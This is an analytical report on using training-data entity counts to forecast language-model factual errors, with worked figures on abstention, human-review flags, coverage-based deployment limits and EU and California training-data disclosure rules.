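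Accuracy rose most on the quarter of PopQA questions about the most popular entities, by an average of 12.3 points across the six models, compared with 7.0 points on the least popular quarter. The reward may therefore mainly help models recall associations they have already learned, although Fan and colleagues did not test this directly.

CorVer probably encourages guessing, because it penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the models gave false answers, which may also have risen. The training could also make counts less useful as a later check. If a model has learned to avoid pairs with a count of zero, a larger share of its remaining errors will involve names that do appear together, and a check for zeros will miss those.

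### Abstaining when a count is low

A system could decline to answer whenever a count is low. Min and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. The PopQA results give an idea of how it would work. GPT-3 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly. If it had declined all of them, it would have avoided about 3,240 wrong answers and lost about 760 right ones. It answered about 41% of the other questions correctly, compared with 35% of the whole set, so most of its remaining answers would still have been wrong.

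Whether the lost answers are worth it depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither. Answering is then worthwhile only if

chance of a correct answer > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the chance must exceed 80%. Of the sentences that Fan and colleagues checked, those with the highest counts were correct 81% of the time, so at that level of harm, high counts alone would barely justify answering.

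A group-level forecast is enough to apply this rule, but the system will then decline some questions about rare facts that the model knows and answer some about common facts that the model gets wrong. Counts also add little if the model already abstains on unfamiliar names. A developer should therefore measure how many false answers the rule prevents, and how many correct ones it loses, among the questions the model would otherwise have answered.

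### Sending answers to a person

When errors have serious consequences, a company can have people check the riskiest answers. Results from Ni and colleagues suggest how well different signals might identify those answers. They used each signal to classify a model's answers as right or wrong, on sets in which neither kind was rare. Classification was correct for 65% of answers using the popularity of the question's entity, 77% using the model's confidence, 79% using the co-occurrence of that entity with the model's answer, and 84% using all three combined.

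Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. For simplicity, assume that each signal is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A flag based on confidence then catches 77% of the errors and wrongly flags 23% of the correct answers. The results for all four flags would be:

| Flag based on | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Answers to review | Errors left | Error rate among unflagged answers |
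|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the question's entity | 650 | 3,150 | 3,800 | 350 | 5.6% |
| Model's confidence | 770 | 2,070 | 2,840 | 230 | 3.2% |
| Co-occurrence with the answer | 790 | 1,890 | 2,680 | 210 | 2.9% |
| Combination | 840 | 1,440 | 2,280 | 160 | 2.1% |

Adding counts and popularity to confidence would catch 70 more errors and reduce the reviewers' work by a fifth. Checking 2,280 answers at random would catch about 228 errors. The popularity of the question's entity is the least useful of these signals, but it is the only one available before the model answers. Co-occurrence does slightly better than confidence here, although confidence was the better predictor when Zhang and colleagues counted wording instead of pairs of entities.

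These figures assume that reviewers catch every error in the answers they check. If they caught 80%, the combined flag would lead to 672 corrections instead of 840. Reviewers could also become careless, because 63% of the answers they check would be correct.

That problem gets worse as models improve. If only 1% of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the combined flag would catch 84 of the 100 errors but would also flag 1,584 correct answers. Reviewers would find one error in about every 20 answers they checked. A flag that works well for a weak model may therefore create too much review work for a strong one, unless the flag gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

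The best flag also depends on the subject. For film directors, co-occurrence correctly sorted 88% of answers into right and wrong, and confidence sorted 82%. For basketball players' birthplaces, co-occurrence sorted 62% correctly and confidence 69%. Few articles mention both a player and a birthplace, so the counts are low whether the answer is right or wrong. When Ni and colleagues trained a flag on one kind of question and used it on another, adding co-occurrence to confidence raised the share sorted correctly by less than one percentage point.

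A company should therefore choose its flag using a sample of its own questions with known answers. Once the system is running, the company should also have people check a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the flag misses. With the combined flag in the table, a random sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain about ten errors.

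## Could such forecasts justify limits on where a model is deployed?

Low counts in the training data could justify a temporary limit on a model's use, until someone has tested the model, but they are too indirect as evidence to justify a permanent one. Such a limit would apply to a whole subject, language or group of people, whereas a flag applies to a single answer.

Using such forecasts to limit deployment is still a proposal. Badhe and colleagues suggest that future rules could include "documented coverage limits" and "scoped use policies", but they don't explain how to set them. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's training-data law sets a minimum number of times a subject must appear in the training data. There is no well-known case of a regulator or developer barring a use because the training data rarely mentioned the subject, though a company could have such a rule without publishing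 it.

### From a count to a rule

A simple measure of coverage is the share of a subject's facts that appear in at least some minimum number of training documents. Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that tells doctors the standard treatment for each of 5,000 rare diseases. The developer takes the diseases and treatments from a medical reference work and counts the training documents that name both. It sorts the diseases into four groups by count and tests the chatbot on 200 diseases from each group, using the same search tools and reasoning settings that doctors will use. The results in this invented example are:

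| Documents naming disease and treatment | Diseases | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 2,000 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 10 to 99 | 1,500 | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| 100 to 999 | 900 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 or more | 600 | 95.5% | 1.5% | 3% |

The company decides that the chatbot should answer no more than 5% of questions wrong. Only the top group meets this limit. The chatbot got three of the 200 questions in that group wrong, so with 95% confidence the true error rate is below about 4.3%. A test of 50 questions would have been too small, because even with no wrong answers the true error rate could have been as high as 7%.

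The simplest rule would bar the chatbot from answering questions about any disease with fewer than 1,000 documents, leaving it able to answer questions on 12% of rare diseases. If doctors asked about each disease once, the rule would prevent about 1,041 wrong answers and 1,988 right ones. These include 600 wrong and 500 right answers for diseases with fewer than ten documents, and 81 wrong and 738 right answers for those with 100 to 999.

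A more flexible rule would let the chatbot answer directly about diseases with at least 1,000 training documents. For diseases with 100 to 999, it would have to show a current source that the doctor can check, and for diseases with fewer than 100, it would refer the doctor to a specialist.

The threshold of 1,000 documents comes from this chatbot's test results. Another model might need 200 or 5,000, so a regulator couldn't sensibly write one number into law for every model. It could instead set the acceptable error rate and have each developer find the document count that meets it.

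Rare diseases are a realistic concern. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the symptoms. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how many training documents about a disease would be enough.

A developer could make a similar list for a language or a population, such as common medical terms in Burmese or the illnesses and public services that matter most to a minority group. These lists are harder to make because someone has to decide what belongs on them.

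### Who could do the counting?

Developers are best placed to count how often something appears in the training data, because they have the corpus and know what they filtered out, repeated or generated. A regulator could ask them for these counts. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office could perhaps use such requests to ask for the counts.

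A hospital that wants to use a model can count how often names appear in the model's training corpus only if that corpus is public. Otherwise it has to use a proxy corpus. A developer could keep its corpus private and still send customers the counts for a list of names they submit. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) already encourages a similar service for copyright holders, in which developers tell them on request whether they scraped content from a particular website.

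### What developers have to disclose

None of the main disclosure rules gives outsiders enough information to count entities. In early December 2026, they stood as follows:

| Rule | Status | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training data |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Postponed to December 2027 for some systems and to 2028 for others | Use suitable data for high-risk systems and look for gaps in it |
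| California's AB 2013 | Applies since January 2026, with a court challenge pending | Publish a high-level summary of the datasets |

Developers complete the Article 53 summary using a template from the European Commission. They report the size of their text data only as less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. They must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the websites they scraped by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. They describe the languages in words and don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. Models released before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

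The Commission hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary of its training data to assess how diverse that data is and, where necessary, to protect linguistic and cultural diversity. A coverage check would serve much the same purpose. But even a complete list of the websites and datasets used wouldn't show how often the text mentions a particular disease.

Many developers disclose less than the template requests. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. In the space for websites, OpenAI lists types of site, such as legal and government resources, and describes the text as multilingual "with strong English coverage". A forecaster could search Common Crawl for a disease, but wouldn't know which pages OpenAI kept or how much of the other training text mentions the disease.

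This vagueness is common. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and most did not state which version of Common Crawl they used. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* website listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. The lab gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

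A high grade doesn't mean that outsiders can count entities either. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) uses grades designed to measure how well a summary answers the template's questions. It gives the summary for Bria 3.2 an A for usefulness. The model's developer trained it only on licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about such data.

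Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a coverage rule. As adopted in 2024, it requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, including the people it is meant for. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance. But Article 10 sets no minimum number of examples and doesn't require developers to publish their counts. It is less clear how far the duty extends to the pretraining corpus when a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's model.

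The EU postponed these obligations in July 2026, shortly before most of them were due to apply. The start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which might include the rare-disease chatbot, is in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

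California's law lists 12 topics that developers must cover, including the sources or owners of their datasets. Developers may give the number of data points "in general ranges", according to AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators had dropped a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic contained only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

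The courts may not allow even this. xAI argues that the law violates its right to free speech, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a judge refused to block the law in March and that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty still applied. California argues that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from. Counts would serve that purpose better, and the number of documents about a disease probably reveals less to a rival than a list of sources does.

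Developers volunteer little beyond what the law requires. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that in its 2025 edition they tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contains. The fall in the average score since 2024 is harder to interpret, because the 2025 edition used new criteria, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

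### Why not just test the model?

A test measures failures directly, while a training-data count only helps predict them. A test can also include everything that affects the final answer, such as retrieval, reasoning and the model's tendency to abstain. If the rare-disease chatbot looks up every treatment in a good medical database, it may answer well about diseases that its training data hardly mentions. A limit based on training counts would then needlessly keep a useful product from doctors.

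The developer in the example could skip the counts and test the chatbot on all 5,000 diseases, because it has a reference work that gives the standard treatment for each. Co-occurrence counts predict accuracy best, but computing them requires knowing the answers, and anyone who knows the answers can usually test the model instead.

Counts are more useful when nobody has an answer key. A developer can count disease names before training a model or hiring doctors to write questions. At infini-gram's speed, counting 5,000 names in more than a trillion tokens would take less than two minutes. These counts are less predictive, but they can show which diseases to test first. A developer that can afford only 500 expert-written questions would learn more by concentrating them on rare diseases than by spreading them evenly across medicine.

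Counts can also cover topics that standard tests leave out. Badhe and colleagues argue that widely used tests rely heavily on exams and trivia, and so neglect subjects such as local history and specialised technical standards. They note that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on a general American bar exam, but that models often invent citations when asked about obscure or local jurisdictions.

An average score can hide a model's weakness on rare topics. If a medical model answers 97% of ordinary questions correctly but only 20% of those about rare diseases, and rare diseases make up 2% of the test, its overall score is still about 95%. Testers could reveal the problem by scoring common and rare diseases separately, using counts of how often each disease appears in the training data to sort them.

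A published threshold would also encourage developers to pad their data. A developer would need to generate at most 4.4 million short texts to give every disease in the example at least 1,000 documents. At 500 tokens each, those texts would total 2.2 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. If a model wrote all the texts about a disease from one outdated article, the document count would rise, but the chatbot would learn the wrong treatment.

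But developers also add generated text to improve a model. OpenAI states that it uses such text for domains and languages where specialised training data is scarce, and varied paraphrases of accurate documents may well help a model learn. Counting only independent, human-written sources would make padding harder, but it would also ignore any improvement from generated text, which only testing can confirm.

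A coverage threshold is therefore best used to decide which applications need testing before release. If a subject's count was low, the system could not be used unsupervised on that subject until it passed a test. Developers would not be excused from testing because a count was high, so they would gain little by padding the counts. Errors in the counts would mostly lead to unnecessary tests instead of unnecessary bans.

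### Who bears the cost of a limit?

Any limit on rarely mentioned subjects would most affect speakers of small languages and groups that few documents describe. But these people also get wrong answers most often when there is no limit. Badhe and colleagues cite research showing that models trained mostly on English make more errors and are less safe in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. In another study they describe, models did well on questions about everyday life in the United States but worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic.

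Whether a ban helps depends on how much harm the errors do and what else people can use. Suppose a chatbot answers 60% of questions in a small language correctly and 25% wrongly. For every 1,000 questions, a ban would prevent 250 wrong answers and take away 600 right ones. If people had no other source, the ban would do more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong answer were more than 2.4 times the benefit of a right one. That may be true for questions about drug doses but probably isn't for homework. If people could ask a nurse who speaks their language, they would lose less from a ban. If they would switch to using the chatbot in English, which they read poorly, the ban might not make them any safer.

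Counts could also lead a regulator to exclude a language unfairly. The study of OLMo-7B in 12 languages showed that a model can answer questions in Arabic using facts it probably learned from English text. The best threshold differed greatly between languages, so a single threshold would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. A count of documents that mention a minority group doesn't show whether those documents are accurate, or whether members of the group wrote any of them.

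Conditions on use can be fairer than a ban. A regulator could require the developer to test the system with native speakers, supply reliable documents in their language or provide access to a person who speaks it. The developer would bear more of the burden of poor coverage, but it might respond by withdrawing the product from a small market. To prevent that, the regulator could allow a launch in the larger languages only once the product meets a minimum standard in the smaller ones, but this could delay a useful product for everyone.

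Collecting more text about a small group can expose its members. Badhe and colleagues note that models are most likely to reproduce rare training examples word for word, and that repeating them to improve recall increases the risk of revealing personal information. For a disease with only a few dozen known patients, a detailed case report could identify one of them. It may then be safer to keep the information in an access-controlled database that the model can search than to train the model on it.
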